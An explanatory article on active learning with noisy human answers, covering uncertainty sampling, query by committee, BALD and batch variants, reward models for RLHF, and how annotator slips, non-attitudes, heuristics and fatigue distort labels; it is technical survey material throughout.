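# Active learning from model uncertainty when people answer noisily

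## What is active learning, and why let a model choose its questions?

Active learning is a kind of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples or questions people answer. Usually, when machine learning relies on people, they first label every example in a collection with the right answer, such as "spam" for an email or "fracture" for an X-ray, and a program then fits a model to the finished set of a few thousand. In active learning, labelling and training alternate, and the partly trained model's predictions determine what people label next. Statisticians study much the same problem as optimal experimental design.

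Letting a model choose its questions is useful because raw material is usually plentiful, while answers are slow to get. In speech recognition, for example, a trained linguist can need ten minutes to transcribe one minute of audio word by word, and nearly seven hours to mark its individual sounds (Settles, 2010, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). Large language models have not ended the shortage, according to people who build language software. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 of them in a poll that closed in January 2025. Of the 138 who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage remains a limiting factor, and only 30% thought machine-generated training data solved the problem for their own tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so the second figure may well have changed.

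### The loop

One of Settles's examples starts with 2,000 posts from Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Half are about baseball and half about hockey, and a program has to learn to tell them apart. A person, called the annotator, labels a handful of posts, and the program trains a first, poor classifier on them. The remaining posts form the pool, and the classifier gives each one a probability of being about hockey. A scoring rule, called the acquisition function, uses these probabilities to rank the possible queries, which are questions to the annotator. The program shows the annotator the top-ranked post. The annotator answers "hockey", the post moves from the pool to the training set with its label, and the classifier trains again. This changes its probabilities and therefore the ranking, and the next round begins.

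The loop often ends when the budget runs out or when accuracy on a separate test set is good enough. Of 33 recent projects that Romberg and colleagues examined, 39% stopped because the budget ran out and 30% because of a test-set result.

Real projects often request labels in batches, since retraining takes time and several annotators may be working at once. The top-ranked examples may all carry much the same information, so choosing them as a batch tends to work badly. Settles reports that such batches generally do worse than random ones, and that better methods make each batch more varied.

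### Where the questions come from

The baseball posts existed before training began, and the program only had to choose among them. Choosing from an existing pool is the most common setup in applied work, but there are two others.

The oldest of the three approaches lets the learner invent its own queries. When Lang and Baum tried this in 1992 on handwritten characters, many of the images their program composed were hybrids of several characters, which human readers could not identify. Invented queries do better when the answer comes from an instrument. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, feeding mutant strains different growth media to see which ones thrived. It spent a third as much on materials as it would have by always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as it would have by choosing experiments at random.

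Language models have since revived the practice of inventing examples. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which a language model writes new examples for people to label, and others in which it also supplies the labels. Because these models write fluently, the examples are no longer gibberish, but they can still be strange.

In the remaining arrangement, examples arrive in a stream, and the learner must either ask about each one or skip it. Typically, it asks whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This suits a small device that cannot store a large pool. An assistant in the middle of a conversation is in roughly the same position, because it has to decide whether to ask now and cannot search a pool for a better question.

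### Scoring uncertainty

The usual way to rank a pool is uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the examples whose answers the current model predicts least confidently. It was the dominant method in the projects Romberg and colleagues examined. With two possible answers, the least certain example is the one whose predicted probability is nearest to one half. With three or more, "least confidently" can mean several things, and researchers commonly use three scores.

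Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into sport, politics and business, and gives one article the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

*Least confidence* is one minus the probability of the most likely label, here 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. It is the model's estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong.

*Margin* is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, here 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A small margin means high uncertainty, so the learner chooses the example with the smallest margin.

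*Entropy* uses the probability of every label. It is the sum of p × −log₂ p over the labels, which here is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. The maximum for three labels is 1.58 bits, reached when all three are equally likely.

The scores can disagree. Take a second article, which the classifier is nearly sure is not about business but cannot otherwise place:

| | First article | Second article |
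|---|---|---|
| Sport, politics, business | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 |
| Least confidence (ask about the highest) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Margin (ask about the lowest) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (ask about the highest) | 1.49 bits | 1.24 bits |

Least confidence and margin both pick the second article, while entropy picks the first. Settles recommends margin or least confidence for reducing classification errors and entropy for producing good probabilities, but the results of experimental comparisons were mixed.

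All three scores can be high for an example that lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another, but resembles nothing else in the pool. Labeling such an example teaches the model very little about the rest. One remedy is to multiply the uncertainty score by the example's average similarity to the other examples in the pool. Because each score is computed from a single model's prediction, it also cannot separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the answer itself and remains however much the model learns.

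### What choosing can gain

The best-known illustration of active learning's promise is a toy example from Settles's survey. It used 400 computer-generated points on a plane, in two round clouds of 200 centred four units apart, and the task was to tell which cloud a point came from. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that here draws a straight line between the classes, reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 points picked at random and 90% when trained on 30 picked by uncertainty sampling. Most of the random points lay deep inside one of the clouds and gave little information about where the line should go, whereas the chosen ones clustered near the border.

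This picture from the early days of the field is limited evidence. It shows a single random sample, evidently an unlucky one, since the ideal line would classify about 98% of such points correctly. The labels were also correct by construction. On the baseball and hockey posts, where Settles averaged over ten splits, the gain after 30 labels was smaller, with 81% accuracy against 73%.

In theory, letting a model choose its questions can sometimes greatly reduce the number of labels it needs. Suppose 1,000 points lie along a line, with every point to the left of an unknown threshold labelled 0 and every point to the right labelled 1. A learner can find the threshold in about ten queries by repeatedly asking for the label of the middle point and discarding the half whose labels the answer determines. The threshold then determines all the other labels. In general, getting the error rate below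 ε this way takes a number of labels that grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for random labelling. For linear classifiers in more than one dimension, however, choosing the questions does not reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case.

Active learning has a good but uneven record in practice. Settles found that most published experiments reported needing fewer labels with it, but noted that publication bias might explain some of this and cited cases where it needed more labels than random selection. The training set is also fitted to the model that chose it, so it may work poorly for a different model. In a survey by Romberg and colleagues, 28 of the 33 respondents who had used active learning with human annotators would do so again. That sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since the survey team personally invited 601 people who had published on active learning.

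### From labels to preferences

Labels suit questions that have a right answer, but much of what people want from a machine has none. Few people could say whether a reply deserves 6.5 or 7 out of 10. In a pairwise comparison, they only have to say which of two options is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or reported that they could not compare them, and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With language models, the two options are usually replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply may still be incorrect because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it only has to be better than the alternative.

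A reward model turns a heap of such comparisons into a score for any single option, including options that nobody has judged. The standard recipe takes a language model and alters its last layer so that it outputs one number, the reward r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model then links rewards to choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts that people choose each option half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula is a simple choice model, meaning a rule for how likely each answer is given what the person values,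 and it already allows for some inconsistency when two options are close.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons of its replies, and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes AI judges doing a growing share of the comparing, but human comparisons remain expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*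 (2025) separates offline RLHF, which works from a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. Active learning can help only with online RLHF, where the learner has new questions to choose.

### Why alignment researchers took an interest

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are especially short of human judgement. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to master a video game, far more than a person can rate. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. Most of the saving came from using a reward model in place of the person. They also trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks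 this way of choosing comparisons made the results worse, and they called it "a crude approximation".

The other reason to let a model choose its questions is safety. If a system can tell when its prediction of what a person wants is unreliable, it can ask before it acts. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes a strict version called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. For each question, the learner must either give a prediction within a small distance ε of a good one, or decline to predict and receive the human's answer. One such learner keeps a hundred candidate predictors, answers when all those with a good record agree to within ε, and asks otherwise. Whenever they disagree, the human's answer reveals some of the bad predictors. Unlike ordinary active learning, which accepts some mistakes along the way so that it can ask fewer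 questions, KWIK learning asks extra questions to avoid mistakes. Its guarantee is hard to extend beyond a small set of predictors or simple linear ones, so it is far from covering modern neural networks.

### The perfect answerer

The loop, the scores and the halving trick all rely on the assumption that the annotator's answers are true. Researchers call such an annotator an oracle. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists four assumptions behind the term: there is only one oracle, it is never wrong, it always answers, and it charges either nothing or the same price for every question. None of these assumptions holds for human annotators.

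Wrong answers are a particular problem for an active learner. If the annotator gets the first query wrong in the search along the line, the learner discards the half that contains the threshold and spends its remaining nine questions in the wrong half. The later answers may all be correct and still not reveal the error. A learner that had labelled points at random would have one wrong label among many correct ones, which would mostly outweigh it.

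## How does a model estimate what it does not know?

A classifier can give a post a 50% chance of being about hockey for two different reasons. The post may only complain about ticket prices, so it could as easily have come from the baseball group, and more training would leave the prediction at 50%. Or the post may be full of players' names that don't appear in the training set, in which case a few more labels would push the prediction close to 0% or 100%. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two posts equally because it uses only the predicted probability.

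The ticket-price post has high aleatoric uncertainty, and the post full of names has high epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty is worth paying an annotator to reduce. A label for the ticket-price post costs as much as any other but barely improves the classifier, and the annotator may also find that post the harder of the two to label.

### The split in formulas

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the split in terms of a model's expected error on a given input:

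total = aleatoric + epistemic

Total uncertainty is the error the model should expect to make. The aleatoric part is the error that a perfect model would still make, and the epistemic part, also called regret, is the rest.

Log loss is −log₂ of the probability a model gave to the answer that came up. Suppose 70% of readers would label a post "hockey", but the model predicts 50%. The model's expected loss is 1 bit, since it gave each answer a probability of one half. A perfect model would predict 70% and still have an expected loss of 0.88 bits, because it could not tell which reader would answer. The regret is the difference, 0.12 bits.

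This calculation requires the true figure of 70%, which a learner almost never has. Paplhám and colleagues could approximate it because they used images that many people had labelled. When each example has only one label, the usual substitute for the true figure is a set of hypotheses, meaning different versions of the model that all fit the answers so far. More data would probably change little where the hypotheses agree, but where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, and an answer could show which.

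### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed using disagreement by training several models on the same answers and asking about an input on which they split evenly. Each model is a random draw from the hypotheses that fit every answer so far.

In the search for a threshold along a line, each hypothesis is one possible position of the threshold. The committee members are random positions in the stretch that the answers have not yet ruled out, so a point that divides them evenly lies near the middle of that stretch. Asking about that point approximates the halving trick without calculating the exact middle, which nobody can do for most models. As the committee grows, the information from each question approaches one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry.

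Freund, Shamir and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, analysed a version with only two members:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from those that fit all the answers so far.
3. If the two predict different labels, ask for the label. Otherwise, skip the example.

The two members disagree half the time on an example that divides the hypotheses fifty-fifty, but only 18% of the time on one that divides them ninety to ten, so the questions asked tend to be ones that split the hypotheses evenly. Freund and colleagues proved that for a broad class of smooth models, including common neural networks, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions. Seung and colleagues pointed out, however, that the members disagree less often as they improve, so each new question takes longer to find.

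The proof also requires every answer to be correct, which Freund and colleagues listed as part of their "main unrealistic assumption". As in the search along a line, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true hypothesis.

### Information gain

When people answer noisily, each hypothesis needs to assign a probability to every possible answer. An answer then rules out no hypothesis, but shifts weight towards those that made it more likely. The value of a question is its information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce, on average, the learner's uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

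Calculating this directly is slow. For each question in the pool and each possible answer, the learner has to work out what it would believe afterwards, which for 10,000 yes-or-no questions means 20,000 trial updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the fact that information is symmetric: the answer tells the learner exactly as much about the hypotheses as the hypotheses tell it about the answer. The same quantity can therefore come from predictions that the learner already has:

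information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was right. This removes the aleatoric part. When log loss measures the error, the result is exactly the regret that the learner should expect, given its hypotheses.

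Three yes-or-no questions show what the subtraction does. In each one the hypotheses fall into two equally weighted halves:

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", by hypothesis | all 50% | half 95%, half 5% | half 51%, half 49% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of each | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.9997 bits |
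| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.0003 bits |

Entropy alone scores all three equally, but information gain scores B far higher. An answer to A leaves even odds on which half is right. If the annotator answers "yes" to B, the odds for the half that predicted 95% rise from even to 19 to 1, and uncertainty about which half is right falls from 1 bit to 0.29.

A committee that only counts votes scores questions B and C the same, because its members split evenly on both. But on C each member gives the two answers nearly equal probability, so learning the answer would provide little evidence for either side. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points on the decision boundary. Entropy sampling and vote-counting committees did badly there, and BALD did well. Across eight real classification datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average,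 but plain entropy did just as well on many of them. Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tests how much it helps to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty perfectly, using a setting where the true probabilities were known exactly. On small ImageNet images, choosing by exact epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy did for the same number of labels. It also reached moderate accuracy with 47.8% fewer queries. Real learners have to estimate the separation, and most of the difficulties start with that estimate.

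### Hypotheses for neural networks

Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, a type of model for which good approximate formulas describe the whole range of plausible hypotheses. A neural network can have thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training produces only one setting of them. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) gives this as one reason deep learning was still rare in active learning. Researchers have since relied mostly on two shortcuts.

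An *ensemble* is a group of networks, often five, that start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Their predictions are similar where the data are plentiful and often differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which video clips to show people. The drawback is that five networks take five times as much training as one.

*Dropout* needs only one network. At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the network, originally to stop it from memorising the data. If the program keeps doing this when the network makes predictions, each random pattern gives a slightly different prediction and can serve as a hypothesis. This takes little computation, but researchers dispute how well the spread of predictions reflects real uncertainty.

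A third approach keeps a proper probability distribution over the weights but restricts it to a small part of the space of possible settings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces one such method, Preference EKF, for reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons of robot movements.

The learner first trains in the ordinary way on eight labelled comparisons, saving copies of the weights along the way. It then uses a standard calculation to find the 200 directions in which those copies vary most. Any candidate reward model can now be described by 200 numbers, each giving the distance to move from the trained weights along one direction. The learner's belief is a bell curve over these numbers, with a mean and a 200-by-200 table recording how uncertain they are and how they vary together. This table has 40,000 entries,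 whereas one covering every weight in a 5,000-weight network would have 25 million.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. Engineers use such filters to track things like a robot's position from noisy sensor readings, and here the "position" is the setting of the reward model:

new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 if they preferred the second. The factor K sets how far each of the 200 numbers moves. It is large where the belief is still wide and the predicted choice is close to even, and nearly zero where one option already looks much better. The same step also narrows the bell curve and needs only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble normally trains again on all the answers. To choose the next query, the program draws 100 reward models from the bell curve and computes the information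 gain of the comparisons in the pool.

Zhou and Biyik tested Preference EKF on 12 simulated tasks, such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each learner could ask 60 questions, and a simulated annotator answered roughly 5–15% of them wrongly. Preference EKF predicted unseen choices better than ensembles and dropout did. It roughly matched the strongest alternative, a sampling method applied to the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. Ensembles took about five times as long as Preference EKF.

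Zhou and Biyik's study is good evidence for Preference EKF as a fast way of tracking uncertainty, but rather poor evidence that 60 well-chosen questions beat 60 random ones. With Preference EKF, chosen questions did better by a margin small enough to be chance (p = 0.077). Ensembles gained far more from choosing but still did worse than Preference EKF. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with entropy or simple disagreement, Preference EKF did no better than with random questions. When they used comparisons from real crowd workers, none of the five methods they tested did better by choosing. They suspect that the workers had differing preferences, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

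### When labels are few

Active learning is supposed to save the most labels at the start, when uncertainty estimates are worst. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few examples, probably because a model fitted to so little data picks odd questions, and they suggested choosing those examples at random. In simulations by Seung and colleagues, a committee of two was barely better than random selection until the examples outnumbered the model's weights. Modern networks often have far more weights than there will ever be labels to train them, although they also learn more from each label than that comparison implies.

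Before the first label, no model has been trained for the task, a situation known as a cold start. Many methods for it use a network trained without labels to group similar examples, then pick a varied selection. *SUGFW+* (2026) instead gets its first uncertainty estimates from SAM, a large general-purpose model that outlines objects in pictures. It runs SAM on medical scans before any training on such scans, and uses SAM's uncertainty about each region to decide which scans a specialist should mark up first. This makes sense as long as SAM's uncertainty is high where the new task is hard.

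### Redundant batches

Because BALD scores one question at a time, it too tends to fill a batch with nearly identical questions. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) gives an example with three patients. Alice and Bob have very similar records and high scores, while Carol's record is different. A program that adds up the scores will pick Alice and Bob, even though the second answer will mostly repeat the first. Picking Carol and one of the other two would be better.

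In the worked example above, suppose a batch contains question B and a near copy of it. Adding their scores gives about 1.43 bits, which is impossible because the learner has only 1 bit of uncertainty about which half of the hypotheses is right. Treating the two answers jointly gives 0.88 bits, so the second question adds only 0.17 bits, about a quarter of its individual score.

*BatchBALD* (2019) replaced the sum with this joint calculation. The full calculation covers every combination of answers, and ten yes-or-no questions already have 1,024, so in practice the program samples combinations to save computing time. There are also too many possible batches to compare them all, so the program builds a batch one question at a time.

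Even so, BatchBALD can pick near-duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which BatchBALD's best batch of two is the same point twice. Answers near that point are noisy, and the noise adds enough uncertainty to the joint calculation to hide most of the overlap. The paper's method instead measures how the hypotheses' predicted probabilities vary together across the batch. Those probabilities contain no answer noise, so two copies of a question count as one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method was faster and more accurate than BatchBALD.

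Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, write that taking the top-scoring questions causes "dramatic performance drops". The size of the drop depends heavily on the data. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% for random selection, 62.8% for BALD and 63.1% for BatchBALD. Margin sampling, which needs no set of hypotheses, reached 63.4%, and BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, reached 64.6%. But if a pool contains enough near-duplicates, BALD can do worse than random selection.

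### Information about what?

Another problem is that BALD selects questions for the information they give about the model's parameters, and some of that information has no effect on the predictions anyone needs. Freund and colleagues had already found an extreme case. Suppose a learner has to find two thresholds, one for temperature and one for pressure. It could ask every question about the temperature threshold, halving the remaining range and gaining a full bit each time, but its errors about pressure would never shrink.

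Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that BALD doesn't consider which inputs the model will be used on, so it tends to ask about irrelevant examples. Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain, measures how much information an answer is expected to provide about the model's predictions on the kinds of inputs it will be used on. Hu and Mussmann built their batch method on this score.

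*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tests a narrower score, which counts only disagreement about the most likely label. Suppose one hypothesis gives a post a 60% chance of being about hockey and another gives it 95%. BALD still adds to the post's score for this disagreement, but the most likely label is "hockey" under both hypotheses, so finding out which is right would not change the label. In the paper's experiments on image data, active learning gained the most from the narrower score.

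Paplhám and colleagues explain why no single measure of uncertainty suits every purpose. Epistemic uncertainty describes one input, whereas active learning would ideally score an input by how much training on its label reduces error across all inputs. An outlier can have high epistemic uncertainty and still not be worth asking people to label. When they ranked 14 estimation methods on images that many people had labelled, some methods came near the top for one purpose and near the bottom for another.

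It is also unclear how well current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. They note that the true quantities may be correlated too, if models make most of their mistakes on ambiguous inputs. The quality of the epistemic estimates also varies by method. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) checked in *probly* whether the estimates were higher for kinds of image that the model had never seen, as they should be. Ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at this, while evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, were among the worst.

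### How far results depend on the experiment

Published comparisons of active-learning methods contradict each other so often that Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues set out to find the reason. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran what they describe as the largest study of its kind. They combined:

- 92 classification datasets, with 100 to 20,000 examples each
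- 28 implementations of selection strategies, taken mostly from public software packages
- six batch sizes, from 1 to 100
- three types of classifier
- five ways of dividing each dataset into training and test examples
- 20 sets of starting labels for each division

That makes about 4.6 million combinations, which took 3.6 million hours of processor time to run. They cut off any strategy that needed more than five minutes to choose its next questions, reasoning that an annotator will wait about as long as a coffee break.

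Only the margin-based strategies beat random selection over the whole grid. Least confidence, entropy and a vote-counting committee came close behind. The strategies differed by less than one percentage point on most datasets, and each did well on some datasets and badly on others.

Small details of the software sometimes mattered more than the choice of strategy. The results from two implementations of a strategy called QUIRE had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Some strategies gave results closer to those of a different strategy in the same package than to those of the same strategy in another package. Even two implementations of random selection had a correlation of only 0.79.

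To see how large an experiment has to be, Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of the grid and checked whether each gave the same ranking of strategies as the full grid. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the ranking depended largely on chance. With about 4,000 or more, it was reliable if the subset was varied. Seven of the 17 earlier studies they list used fewer than 4,000 combinations, which largely explains the contradictions.

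The grid is weaker evidence against information gain than it first appears. None of the 28 implementations is called BALD, but one, a committee that scores disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, computes the same quantity in its standard form. It finished far behind the committee that counts votes. However, the ranking scores any run that crashed or timed out as zero, and implementations varied so much that the formula may not explain the result. The classifiers were also small and the datasets modest in size. Most importantly, Gonsior and colleagues left label noise out of the grid, so each simulated annotator returned the recorded label.

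## In what ways do people answer wrongly or inconsistently?

Real annotators misread questions, get tired, guess, and disagree with one another about the right answer, unlike the simulated annotators in Gonsior and colleagues' grid. Researchers call all of this label noise, meaning any difference between the answer given and the answer the learner is meant to learn.

The usual remedy is to ask several people and go with the majority. How well this works depends on how often a single answer is right. Suppose a question has two options, each person picks the right one 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of five answers is then right 94% of the time. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 59% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time, and asking more people lowers that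 further.

| Kind of noise | Do more answers average it out? |
|---|---|
| Random slips, such as a misread reply | Yes, quickly |
| Errors on close or difficult questions | Yes, but slowly, and only if people do better than chance |
| Bias from mental shortcuts | No, if people share the shortcut |
| Fatigue and mood | Only if the extra answers come from other people or other times |
| Abstention | Only if somebody else can answer |
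| Real disagreement | No, more answers only measure the split more precisely |

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Two people answering at random would agree on about half of all two-option questions. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of language-model replies. The paper gives 60–75% as a range for comparison. Agreement can be much lower when the judgement is delicate. For *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts chose the more appropriate of two counselling replies to someone having a panic attack. Their agreement was 0.415 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because they judged only 50 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.62.

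How often people agree also depends a lot on the question. The two annotators for *PairPref* (2026) judged 400 situations in which an assistant had access to one of its user's preferences. They agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied, but picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies only 62% of the time.

When two people disagree, one of them may have slipped, or they may want different things. Asking the same person twice mostly removes the second explanation. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions they had once put to ChatGPT themselves. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. A person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would produce that figure, since 0.8²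 + 0.2² = 0.68. (The scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been ties, not reversals.)

The same ten people were more consistent about replies they had first called "much better" (74%) than about those they had called "slightly better" (59%). The Bradley–Terry model predicts less consistent choices when the options are close. The gap could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons, but it led the researchers to leave the slight preferences out of their reward-model experiments.

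*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much more stable answers when annotators rated how similar two replies were. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale. Perhaps similarity is easier to judge consistently because it doesn't require a preference. Consistency can also vary within one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then did it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels.

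The average of many people's answers can be stable even when individual answers are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how chatbots should place advertisements in their replies. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two estimates matched with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, so random errors had largely cancelled out. This test cannot detect a bias that all the annotators shared, because it would appear in both halves.

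### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some issues, people asked the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this also happens when people rate language models.

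Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, who had scored an identical prompt and reply more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because people have little reason to prefer one routine greeting over another, and they put 57% of the cases in this group. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. A few cases looked like slips, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt.

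These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The sorting is also partly circular, since it uses the content of the exchange to tell a non-attitude from a constructed preference. The inconsistency itself is harder to dispute. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that differed only in wording. In 17% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and the other version 0.

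Averaging does little when people have no preference. A thousand of their answers will converge on a tie or, if everyone sees the same wording, on whatever that wording favours.

There is also some evidence that less consistent annotators give systematically lower ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would be unlikely to shift the average that much. But some of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The difference also doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward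 model.

### Mental shortcuts

People who classify many cases often use rules of thumb, or heuristics, that rely on a few facts and ignore the rest. When a heuristic gets a case wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time that case comes up. *Active learning with human heuristics* (Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues, 2024) tested how these repeated errors affect an active learner by using two heuristics to supply the labels in place of people.

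- A *fast-and-frugal tree* checks at most three features, one at a time, and any check can settle the answer. A nurse using one might call a patient high-risk because of low blood pressure alone, and look at age only if the blood pressure was normal. In the experiment, each check was simply whether a feature was above or below its median.
- A *tallying* rule counts how many features point towards an answer, and gives that answer if the count is high enough. Every feature has the same weight.

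The experiments used three types of classifier and 15 public datasets, mostly medical, with two possible answers each. With correct labels, accuracy averaged over the whole run of questions was 80.8% for random selection and 82.3% for entropy sampling. When the heuristics supplied the labels, accuracy fell to 73.4% for random selection and 73.7% for entropy sampling, so entropy sampling lost most of its advantage. Weighting uncertainty by similarity to the rest of the pool, a standard remedy for outliers, did slightly worse than random selection.

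The heuristics made most of their mistakes on examples near the median of the features they used. An example just above the median may be nearly identical to one just below it, but the tree treats them as opposites. A learner that favours typical examples therefore tends to choose those most likely to be labelled wrongly.

As a correction, Ravichandran and colleagues propose inverse information density, which reverses the similarity weighting. It subtracts an example's similarity to the rest of the pool from its uncertainty. Similarity is measured only on features that correlate with the labels collected so far. The learner then asks about unusual examples, which the heuristics usually get right. With logistic regression, this method had the best accuracy on 13 of the 15 datasets when the tree supplied the labels and on 12 when tallying did. With correct labels, it did about as well as entropy.

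The paper describes the new method as an 87% improvement over entropy, the best alternative. That figure compares their gains over random selection, which were 0.6 percentage points for the new method and 0.3 for entropy. The wrong labels lowered performance by about seven points, and no way of choosing questions recovered more than a small part of that loss. More answers from the same heuristic would mainly train the model to copy the heuristic more closely. The experiment also assumed, without checking, that real annotators label this way.

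### Fatigue and mood

A tired annotator's error rate changes during the session. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reviews research that links fatigue to lapses of attention and errors of judgement, and good moods to better work. The figures come from work other than annotation. In one study, workers handling sales calls were 12% more productive for each extra point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. In another, students who had watched a comedy or eaten a sugary snack did better at adding two-digit numbers.

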